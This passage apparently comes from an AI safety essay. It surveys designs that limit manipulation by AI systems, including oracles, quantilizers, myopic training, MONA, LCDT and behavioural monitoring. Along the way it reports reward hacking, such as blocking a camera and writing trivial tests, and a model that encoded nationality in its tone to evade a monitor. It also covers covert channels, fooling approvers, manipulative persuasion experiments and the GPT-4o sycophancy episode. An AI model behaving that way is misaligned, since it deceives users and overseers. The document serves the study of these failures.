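Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction is erased before anyone reads it, company number $i$ earns $26 - i$. If it is published, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody read the prediction.

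For the same company, an oracle scored on its published predictions would score best by answering 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing that prediction would make it come true by raising the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle also raises the profit, by 1.8, but this doesn't improve its score.

The design restricts the questions people can usefully ask, because the scorer must be able to check an answer that nobody has read. "Will this treatment work?" is a usable question only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. A language tutor could not work this way, because its purpose is to change the person who reads its answers.

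Erasures also slow learning. If they hide one answer in 100, the oracle has to answer about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 of them. Holtman proposes a version in which people read every answer, but the system plans as if they always saw a blank screen. The system then has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, even though nobody ever sees one. Holtman suggests basing these predictions on occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

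### Choosing from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people do read the answers, but the oracle can only choose from a short list. The list might be "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. In the stock example, the reward ranges from 1 for naming the week's best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

An output of $n$ bits can take at most $2^n$ different values. Whatever the reader's psychology, the system can therefore choose among at most $2^n$ effects on that reader. With 5 bits, it has 32 answers. A chatbot that writes 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has

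$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits},$$

or $10^{2500}$ possible answers.

A list of 32 answers is short enough to test on people. If 3,000 people read an answer and it harms none of them, developers can be about 95% confident that it would harm fewer than one similar reader in 1,000. Testing all 32 answers this way takes 96,000 readers, whereas nobody could test even a tiny fraction of the chatbot's possible answers.

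The counting bound limits how many effects the system can choose from, but not how bad they are or whether the system gains from them. The small recommender needs only one bit to choose between political and apolitical posts, but still has an incentive to stir up its user.

A short answer can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two shares would rise by 3% and 2% if the oracle said nothing, and a recommendation adds 2 percentage points to whichever share it names. Either answer would come true, so the oracle decides which share rises more. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. But checking whether a question meets this condition requires knowing how people will react.

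### Who decides that a list is safe?

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This estimate is an assumption about people. It seems reasonable for the danger they have in mind, because "yes" or "no" alone is unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI system. Other kinds of manipulation may need very little text. The language tutor could flatter its pupils even if it could reply only "correct", "wrong" or "brilliant". The harm an answer can do also depends on the question. "Yes" does little damage in reply to "Will it rain?" but could do a lot in reply to "Is my doctor lying to me?"

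Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine developers who trust any 5-bit message but need a 10-bit answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The developers have checked the 32 messages that each oracle can send, but not the 1,024 combinations. If the developers cannot verify the first half until the second arrives, both oracles can gain by sending half of a dangerous message.

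If we check and reward the first answer before asking for the second, and reward each oracle only for its own answer, the oracles no longer have an incentive to cooperate. But readers still remember earlier answers. After ten 5-bit answers, a reader has seen one of about $10^{15}$ possible sequences, so testing each answer separately doesn't show how a whole conversation will affect the reader.

Some questions also bring human judgement back into the reward. To find out which research project is most likely to succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke would fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. The answer then affects the reward through the judges' opinions, so the oracle could gain by naming a project that impresses them instead of one that works.

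### Sampling from behaviour that people trust

Developers can also take the list of possible replies from a source they trust. Suppose a careful human adviser writes 32 replies independently, and the system sends the one with the highest expected score. Even if that is always the most harmful reply, its harm cannot exceed the harms of all 32 added together, so the expected harm is at most 32 times that of one reply chosen at random. Developers don't need to list the ways replies can harm people for this limit to hold.

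Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied similar reasoning to a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts with a trusted distribution $D$, such as all the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best tenth. Restricting the choice to that fraction makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, which is never negative, then

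$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

Picking from the best tenth therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the best hundredth by at most 100. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The protection is only as good as the trusted distribution. Suppose that distribution consists of salespeople's replies, 1% of which manipulate the customer, and that those replies sell best. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer samples from the best-selling tenth, which includes all the manipulative replies, so it manipulates customers 10% of the time. With $q = 0.01$, it manipulates them every time.

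The trusted distribution usually comes from records of what people have done. For a chatbot, it could be replies that people have written, or a language model that imitates human text and hasn't been trained further to raise a score. But such a model also imitates the manipulation in its training text. Developers would have to judge how often replies from either source are manipulative, though they could do this from a sample without knowing every possible tactic.

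Long conversations weaken the protection. If a quantilizer picks each of ten messages from the best tenth, a harmful sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI accordingly lists repeated games among situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly, and a conversation is a repeated game because each message can build on the last.

Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the quantilizer's overall performance guarantee also requires an upper limit on how much good an action can do without the score counting it. Suppose half of an adviser's replies do readers a great deal of uncounted good, and the other half do equal harm. The adviser seems harmless on average, but a quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half.

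Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, the system earned points for making a one-legged robot lean forward, although the real aim was for it to travel far without falling. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the real aim than systems that maximised the score. They clearly beat plain imitation of people on the robot task, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's systems had to estimate the trusted distribution from a limited number of recordings, so their behaviour could depart from the theory.

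*When to use quantilization* concludes that the method helps most when some actions are fairly common among people and also much better than average. If an unusually good reply is too rare in the trusted source, the quantilizer will seldom send it. A smaller $q$ would make such replies more common but weaken the limit on harm.

### Keeping the system ignorant of people

Developers can also limit what a system knows. Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on AI systems that do not model people at all. They imagine a system that designs a city's mass transit and supplies arguments and measurements for its plan. If it knows about transit but not about its judges, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good.

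Suppose one of a system's plans in ten is good, and all the good plans look good to its judges, but so do 2% of the bad ones, by accident. A plan that looks good then has about an 85% chance of being good. If the system knows its judges well enough to make every bad plan look good, that chance falls to 10%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that high scores become a worse and worse measure of what the student knows.

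They also argue that modelling people is very close to manipulating them, so a programming error is more dangerous in a system that already understands human weaknesses.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise several objections to their own proposal. A transit network serves people, so it is hard to describe the task without giving the system information about them. Abstract puzzles also contain some information about their designers. If judges keep rejecting flawed plans and rebuilding the system, they may select a system whose flaws they cannot see, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than when the system models its judges.

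Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so keeping them ignorant of people in general would mean building a very different kind of system. Developers can more easily withhold facts about a particular user. This may not protect people much, since user profiles barely improved predictions of belief change in the PUPPET conversations. But that result is about predicting belief change, and profiles might still help a chatbot cause it.

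Limiting what the system knows also leaves the incentive in place, because the path criterion doesn't depend on the system's knowledge. The small recommender gains by showing political posts to everyone, even if it knows nothing about any of its users. The search that produced the altered photographs didn't need a model of human psychology either.

A system that can try different messages and observe how people respond will soon learn about them, so developers would have to withhold the responses too. They would then lose a way to supervise the system, because people who correct its reasoning as well as its final answers also teach it about themselves.

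### Are channels easier to list than mental features?

All limits on output assume that developers know how the output can reach people. Computer security faces a similar problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how a customer can use someone else's program without it leaking the customer's data to the program's owner.

The program could write the data to a file or send it as a message. More subtly, it could encode a few bits in the bill its owner receives, or repeatedly open and close a file while another program checks whether the file is in use. It could also vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that another program can read the data from changes in speed. Lampson calls routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that they are typically side effects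 of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs doesn't necessarily remove them.

An oracle could have such channels too. If it has 32 answers and can choose which second of a minute to answer in, it has 1,920 possible outputs, so each answer can carry almost 11 bits instead of 5.

Lampson says that preventing every leak requires listing and blocking every channel. He expects the list to be surprisingly long but finite, and doubts that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Developers therefore cannot be sure they have listed every channel, just as analysts cannot be sure they have listed every mental feature.

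Channels are still easier to deal with, because engineers can redesign a computer in ways they can't redesign a mind. They could release every answer on the minute, so that the oracle couldn't choose the timing. Lampson recommends letting the customer, rather than the program, determine what goes into each channel. When that is impractical, engineers can limit how much information the channel carries, even if they don't know what the program might send through it.

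Lampson's problem is also harder in one respect, because the program's owner is waiting to decode the leaked data, while a reader usually isn't. A message encoded in small changes in a computer's speed cannot flatter someone who doesn't know it is there, although another program could detect it and pass it on in words. A list of channels to readers could plausibly be complete for an isolated machine that prints one of 32 answers at fixed times. An AI agent that can browse the web, run programs and send email has far more channels, some of which go through other people.

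Lampson also describes a rule that would work without a list: forbidding the confined program from calling any other program. He considers it impractical because even ordinary requests to read a file can leak data. A completely isolated AI system would also be impractical, since nobody could use its answers.

### The cost in usefulness

Limits on output work best when people need a choice rather than an explanation. A hospital could ask a low-bandwidth oracle which of 32 drugs to test next, which takes a 5-bit answer, then test the drug and reward the oracle for the result. Conveying the information in a 500-token answer would take about 1,660 of these 5-bit answers, and people would have to check each one before asking for the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into small parts and check separately. Explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient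 does not divide this way, because the patient needs the whole explanation, and its quality depends partly on how the patient reacts.

Quantilizers can hold a conversation, but MIRI acknowledges that avoiding extreme strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as its risks. Systems that know nothing about people may be limited to problems like theorem proving, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that it isn't clear how to turn solutions to such problems into a better future.

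Milder limits would leave a chatbot more useful, but it would still have too many possible replies to check. Even a chatbot limited to ten tokens per reply could produce $10^{50}$ different replies.

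## Does a short planning horizon close the routes the model misses?

A chatbot with $10^{50}$ possible replies may still gain nothing from gradually changing its user if it is scored only on its present reply. Researchers call this short-sightedness myopia. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* describes a simple version, a system with a discount rate of zero, which gives no weight to rewards after the present step. If such a system's task is to imitate a person, it will never imitate them badly now to make them easier to imitate later.

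### Cats, pandas and the next click

Holtman's example of five cat or panda links illustrates the effect. The user leaves at the first link they don't click. They click each cat link with probability 0.5. They click the first panda link with probability 0.4 and, if they do, click every later one. Over $n$ links, the expected number of clicks is therefore $1 - 0.5^n$ for cats and $0.4n$ for pandas.

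| Links the system counts | Clicks from cats | Clicks from pandas | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Cats |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Pandas |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.20 | Pandas |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.00 | Pandas |

A system that plans all five links shows pandas, and so does one that plans only two. A system that counts only the next click shows a cat, and after each cat click it faces the same choice and shows another.

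The path-specific version of this recommender also chose cats, but its designers had to name the user's interest in pandas as a feature and estimate what it would otherwise have been. One-step scoring doesn't require a theory of why pandas captivate people, because the analyst can draw a single node for the whole person at each turn. The current post can affect the current click through the person's mind at that moment. Its effects on their mind in later turns can change only later clicks, which don't count toward the score, so no path to the score runs through those turns, even if psychologists have no name for the effects.

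### Influence that pays at once

A short horizon doesn't remove the incentive for influence that increases reward within the same step. Suppose a false headline about a dying panda raises the chance that the user clicks the first panda link from 0.4 to 0.6. The one-step system now shows panda links, and the user becomes as obsessed with pandas as under a five-link plan.

How much a short horizon leaves open depends on what developers count as a step. Choosing a link is a brief step, but a single chatbot reply can flatter a reader, frighten them and ask for money. If the step is a whole conversation, the system can gain from anything it achieves by the end. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, one open conversation moved opinion far more than all the covert argument did.

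### Selection can look further ahead than the system

Even slow influence can return if something outside the system rewards it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their own future inputs, as when a recommender changes who its users are or what they like. They call an incentive for such changes hidden if a system would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited training. They worry that an apparently harmless change to the training method can reveal the incentive.

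They tested this with a game in which a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it half a point now and brings it a full point in the next round. These are its scores:

| Last round's choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more in the present round, so a system that ignores the future should defect every time. It then averages −0.5, whereas constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperating, like the first panda post, gives up some reward now to gain more later.

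With a discount rate of zero and ordinary training, the systems almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the systems often learned to cooperate. One reason is that a system that has been cooperating still benefits from its previous round when the systems are compared. It therefore tends to outscore a steady defector and be copied more often, without any individual system having to plan ahead.

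Even without selection, a Q-learner with a discount rate of zero came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A Q-learner stores an average score for each action. Because it usually repeats its last action, it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when the score is 0, and mostly defects just after defecting, when the score is −0.5. It therefore credits the current action with a benefit that the previous action produced. This failure required a particular starting point, including a planted memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always defected.

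Krueger and colleagues also built the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Each system learned to predict which article a user would click. Selecting the most accurate of 20 systems every ten steps made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among systems more than 60% accurate, those trained with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it.

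A company can create the same pressure without any special algorithm. Suppose it tries two one-step recommenders for a month, one that happens to favour cats and another that favours pandas, and keeps whichever brings more clicks per visit. It will keep the panda version, which brings 2.0 clicks per visit compared with 0.97 for the cat version. An analyst who diagrams only the training of each recommender will miss the incentive to make users obsessed with pandas. To find it, the analyst has to treat the company's choice of recommender as the decision and the month's clicks as the utility.

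Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the systems through separate copies of the environment, so a system that invests in one group of users has moved on before the benefit arrives. Another system gets that benefit, and investing no longer helps a system survive selection. In the game, context swapping lowered cooperation to near its level without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten systems and selection after every round. It also stopped the Q-learner from settling on cooperation.

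In the recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift that came with selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to that setting because the groups of users grow apart and need different recommendations. A company could instead select on the first click alone, but it would have to ignore the monthly figures it uses to judge its business.

### Approval in place of the future

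Strict myopia also rules out a great deal of useful behaviour. A language tutor that counted only today's quiz would never teach grammar that pays off next month. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is an attempt to keep one-step training without this loss. At each step, an overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues then train the system to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

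$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would count the later rewards themselves instead of relying on approval. The overseer can be a person or an AI system and can take months over the judgement, but must not base it on what the action actually leads to.

In the panda example, the cat post earns 0.1 more immediate reward than the panda post. If the overseer sees no difference between the posts, the cat post stays ahead. The panda post regains the lead only if the overseer rates it more than 0.1 above the cat post. The overseer might do so because of a sound judgement that the user would benefit, or by mistake.

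Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to show which incentives the method removes. The system still has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action and both rewards for the present step. It has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, because no path from the present action to the present score runs through them.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a combination of steps that its designers would reject. In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewrite. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

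Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions became nearly perfect, and the monitor flagged almost nothing. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. Under MONA, with the same rewards for each step, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer changed its performance. MONA worked even though the monitor's designers had listed the wrong signs to look for. It didn't reward the first step for the success of the second, so training gave the model no incentive to develop a code.

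In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and had to run it against them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. MONA produced lower scores on the model's own tests but better programs, as judged by a separate set of tests.

The third experiment used a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released results that a neural network cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA, it cheated in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that already cheated, and MONA removed the behaviour. So approval can sometimes correct a bad habit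 as well as remove the incentive to form one, provided that the overseer rates the habit below the alternative.

That 99.9% depended on approval calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this with approval from two simple classifiers, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

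Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer failure when they tied approval to outcomes. In the loan task, they let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used its result as the approval for the rewrite. The system soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again, because the copy responded to it. For a recommender, the equivalent would be basing approval on how many clicks a user eventually gave, which would bring back the reward for making users obsessed.

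### Can the system fool its approver?

Under MONA, an approver still has to judge how a step will affect people in the long run, and the approver's model of human psychology is as finite as the analyst's. But training gives no extra credit for effects the approver doesn't foresee. If the approver doesn't foresee that pandas will captivate the user, a post that captivates gets the same approval as one that doesn't. Ordinary training would reward the extra clicks whether or not anyone had foreseen them.

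Equal credit may not be enough, however. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) points out that trivial tests are also correct, so an overseer who checked only for correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones. The outcome would then depend on which kind the model already tended to write. Lindner replies that the language model that did the rating probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, as a human would, and he expects that the groundwork for a hack will usually look odd enough to lose some approval. That is plausible for blocking a camera, but less so for a friendly remark that begins to make a lonely user dependent on a chatbot, because the remark could look like good service.

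The approver can also foresee a consequence and misjudge it. Filan describes an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. The approver reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book. If they imagine propaganda that they have come to like, or that they fail to recognise as propaganda, they approve the paragraph. One-step training then rewards the opening of a long manipulation, because the approver has done the planning.

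The system has a direct incentive to encourage such mistakes, because approval is part of its score and its actions can affect that score through the approver's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the system still gains by making its plan look as good as possible, and that each step towards a disastrous hack might seem best to the people judging it. They offer no guarantee against this. MONA also cannot stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, since a single agreeable reply can be enough to win approval.

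Moving the incentive from the user to an approver still helps in many cases. Developers can choose approvers who know the common tricks, give them time, and have several judge the same step, which they can't do for millions of users. The advantage disappears when the approver is the user, as in a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings of single replies. The experiments provide little evidence about how well human approvers would resist manipulation, because in all of them the approval came from language models or calculations rather than people.

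A short planning horizon also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could produce such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. They wrote in 2025 that current systems probably didn't need the method, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice now looks outdated, because MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes test results in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt.

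### Ignoring influence on other agents

A horizon measured in time misses manipulation that works quickly. Hubinger and Shimi (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose making a system short-sighted about other agents instead. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, applies the same rule after altering the system's causal model. It cuts the last arrow on every path from the system's decision to another agent's decision or to one of the system's own future decisions.

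The system then calculates as though nothing it does could alter anyone's choice. It fills in each choice using a fixed prior guess about its own behaviour. Suppose the recommender's prior is a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a panda. It expects a click with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.49$$

whichever post it considers. The false headline about the dying panda wouldn't help either, because the system would not count its effect on the user's decision to click.

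But honest recommendations would score no higher than false ones. Every post scores 0.49, so the recommender has no reason to prefer posts the user would like. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that an LCDT system could not ask a person to open a door, and that it would be indifferent between all its actions if its score came from a person's approval. LCDT and MONA therefore don't combine easily when the approver is human.

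They suggest using LCDT for simulation instead. A system could predict what a careful person would answer and score itself on how well its output matches, which requires no influence over anyone. In one example game, a system earns points for copying a person. If it fails in every early round, the person copies it in the final round, which earns more points than the failures lose. An ordinary planner therefore fails the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT system ignores its effect on the person's final choice, so it copies them correctly from the start.

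Ignoring real effects can also make a system careless. In a comment on the proposal, Joe Collman imagines an LCDT system that considers burning a kite while someone is flying it. The system must assume that this won't change the person's decisions, so it predicts that they will keep steering a kite that no longer exists. Collman worries that such a system might seriously harm people for a trivial gain, because its model leaves out how they would respond.

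Collman also describes a way around the cut. Someone is about to press one of two buttons, and the system swaps the wires behind the buttons. This changes what the person's choice does without influencing the choice itself. One reply is that an LCDT system would have no reason to hide the swap, so overseers could catch it during training. Collman answers that correcting the swaps people notice could leave unnoticed ones in place.

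### What counts as an agent?

All of this requires a causal model in which someone has marked the agents. If the model represents a person as neurons and muscles, with no node for a decision, LCDT has no arrow to cut. Hubinger and Shimi say that the guarantees then disappear and the system may deceive the person like any other planner. The perfect emulation of the gambler had the same problem, since nothing in it was labelled as the gambler's decision.

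Marking agents is still a much smaller task than listing mental features. The designers of a recommender know that the user is an agent, so they can mark the whole person without knowing anything about panda obsessions. The task is harder when a system has learned its own model of the world. Holtman points out that one node in such a model might represent the people in a room as well as the vases and the conveyor belt. Cutting the arrow to that node would stop the system from planning to move a vase, but keeping the arrow would let it plan to manipulate the people.

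Hubinger and Shimi hope that learned models will have "agent" as a natural category, since a model trained on human writing has to represent people who want things and make choices. They also suggest teaching the system to treat too many things as agents, as humans do. A system that mistook a thermostat for an agent would only lose the ability to plan on using it to change the temperature.

Some influence doesn't pass through a decision. Suppose developers score a video system on viewers' heart rates to measure excitement. A flashing image can raise someone's heart rate without their choosing anything, much as the *Pokémon* episode caused seizures. If the developers have marked only viewers' choices, LCDT leaves this route open. To close it, they would have to mark the viewer's whole body, and the system could then no longer plan to excite anyone.

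## Can monitoring behaviour and its effects catch what the analysis misses?

Behavioural monitoring, which means watching a system's outputs and their effects on people, can reveal problems nobody predicted. For example, a television company that never thought of flashing images as a danger could still notice that its viewers were having seizures. Monitoring can also catch manipulation that a system has no incentive for, such as flattery a language model picked up from novels, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the system behaves as it does.

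If the makers of the language tutor worry about flattery, they can monitor its outputs by reading its messages, or having another language model read them, and counting the flattering ones. They can monitor its effects by checking whether its pupils come to trust it more than pupils who learn from a textbook trust their book.

Reading the messages requires a list of tactics. A reviewer who is looking for flattery may pay no attention to a message that makes a pupil anxious. Measuring effects doesn't require such a list. If $Y$ is an outcome such as trust, the tutor's average effect on it is

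$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{tutor}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{baseline}}],$$

and this difference includes every route from the messages to trust, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Counting people's choices, for example, would have exposed the adversary that steered them by timing their rewards.

Monitoring still requires someone to choose which outcome to measure and what baseline to compare it with. If the designers measure only pupils' trust in the tutor, they won't notice if pupils lose trust in their parents. A list of outcomes covers only some of what can change in a person, so it is a partial human model, as is a list of tactics, which covers only some of the ways a message can influence someone.

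### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, monitored both outputs and effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements.

Participants first gave their view on a question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. With half of these people, the model was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, and with the other half, not to deceive anyone or make things up.

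Participants then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or by giving up part of a small bonus to donate to a charity, invest in a fund or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were made up, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

This table gives the share of people who crossed to the side that the model or the cards argued for, among those who started on the other side:

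| Topic | Model told to use tactics | Model given only the aim | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

A language model judge also searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and vilifying an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for tactics and in 8.8% when they didn't. Although the tactics appeared more than three times as often when called for, the difference in how many people changed sides, 49% versus 46%, was not statistically significant.

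The extra instructions didn't significantly change how many people switched sides on investments either, but they did on supplements. They also made people who already favoured a fund more likely to move further towards it. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict their success, so developers should measure both. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the evidence for this conclusion is strongest there.

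People changed their views less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where the model vilified a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. But they suggest that a simple count of manipulative tactics could mislead developers. If a new version made fewer appeals to guilt but vilified groups slightly more often, the count could fall while the model became more persuasive.

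### What the measured effects leave out

When the topic was policy or health in these experiments, participants in India were less likely than the others to strengthen an existing view, but more likely to commit to an action or give up money. Someone who measured only those changes in belief would have underestimated the effect on what people did.

The baseline mattered too. On health, the model that had only an aim changed fewer minds than the cards, perhaps because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups and changed more minds than the cards on the other topics. The same model might have looked effective against weaker cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows only how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does.

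Developers also can't tell from a change of view whether the model persuaded someone with good reasons or manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". To identify manipulation, developers have to go back to the messages and decide which ones bypass people's judgement.

### Recognising a tactic

That decision is hard even with a list. The judge in the DeepMind experiments was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts labelled a few of these replies, and their agreement was low with both the judge (0.15) and the ordinary people (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

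*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a similar problem. Two researchers labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot, and their agreement was only moderate, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model given the same text matched their labels hardly better than chance, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

Developers could ask users whether they noticed any manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that users may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them can lead them to say yes. Users are also least likely to report the most covert manipulation.

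### Warning people during the conversation

If a monitor has the right labels, showing them to users can help. The DISARM study tested 488 people in the United States with an interface that does this. They asked a chatbot for advice without knowing it had a harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money.

About half of the participants used an interface that warned them, after the chatbot's third reply, that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without the interface.

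Before each reply, the chatbot planned which of the 17 tactics catalogued in the PUPPET study to use, if any, and the interface's labels came from this plan. A manipulative system in ordinary use might not have a plan that a monitor could read, and it might use tactics that aren't on the list.

The list may also account for only part of the benefit. Everyone who saw the labels also saw the general warning, which doesn't depend on the list, and the study didn't test the warning alone. It also didn't test the interface on an honest chatbot, so it can't show how often such warnings would make people reject good advice.

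Many people didn't resist even when the labels were correct. About 40% of the messages from people using the interface just continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. The interface lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than it lowered their willingness to act on its advice. The study measured beliefs after a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether people would keep heeding the labels after seeing hundreds of them.

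### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Incentive analysis would have flagged the new reward, as it would any reward based on human feedback. But OpenAI already took into account whether users liked a response, so the flag would have given it little reason to treat this update differently from earlier ones.

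Before release, OpenAI tested the model's personality and its skills in areas such as maths and coding. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. It also gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, which responses they preferred and how they used the model. Most of the results looked good. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company was researching emotional reliance.

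The effect that the trial with users mainly measured was how much they liked the model. Flattery can increase that, so the flaw may have improved the results.

The best warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. This kind of testing has an advantage over a fixed list because people can sense that something is wrong before they can name it. But a vague impression is also easy to dismiss. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

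The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Monitoring the model in use caught what the earlier tests had missed, but only after the update had reached the public. The problem was also easier to catch because the flattery was blatant, and users have much less to complain about when manipulation is covert.

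### What developers test

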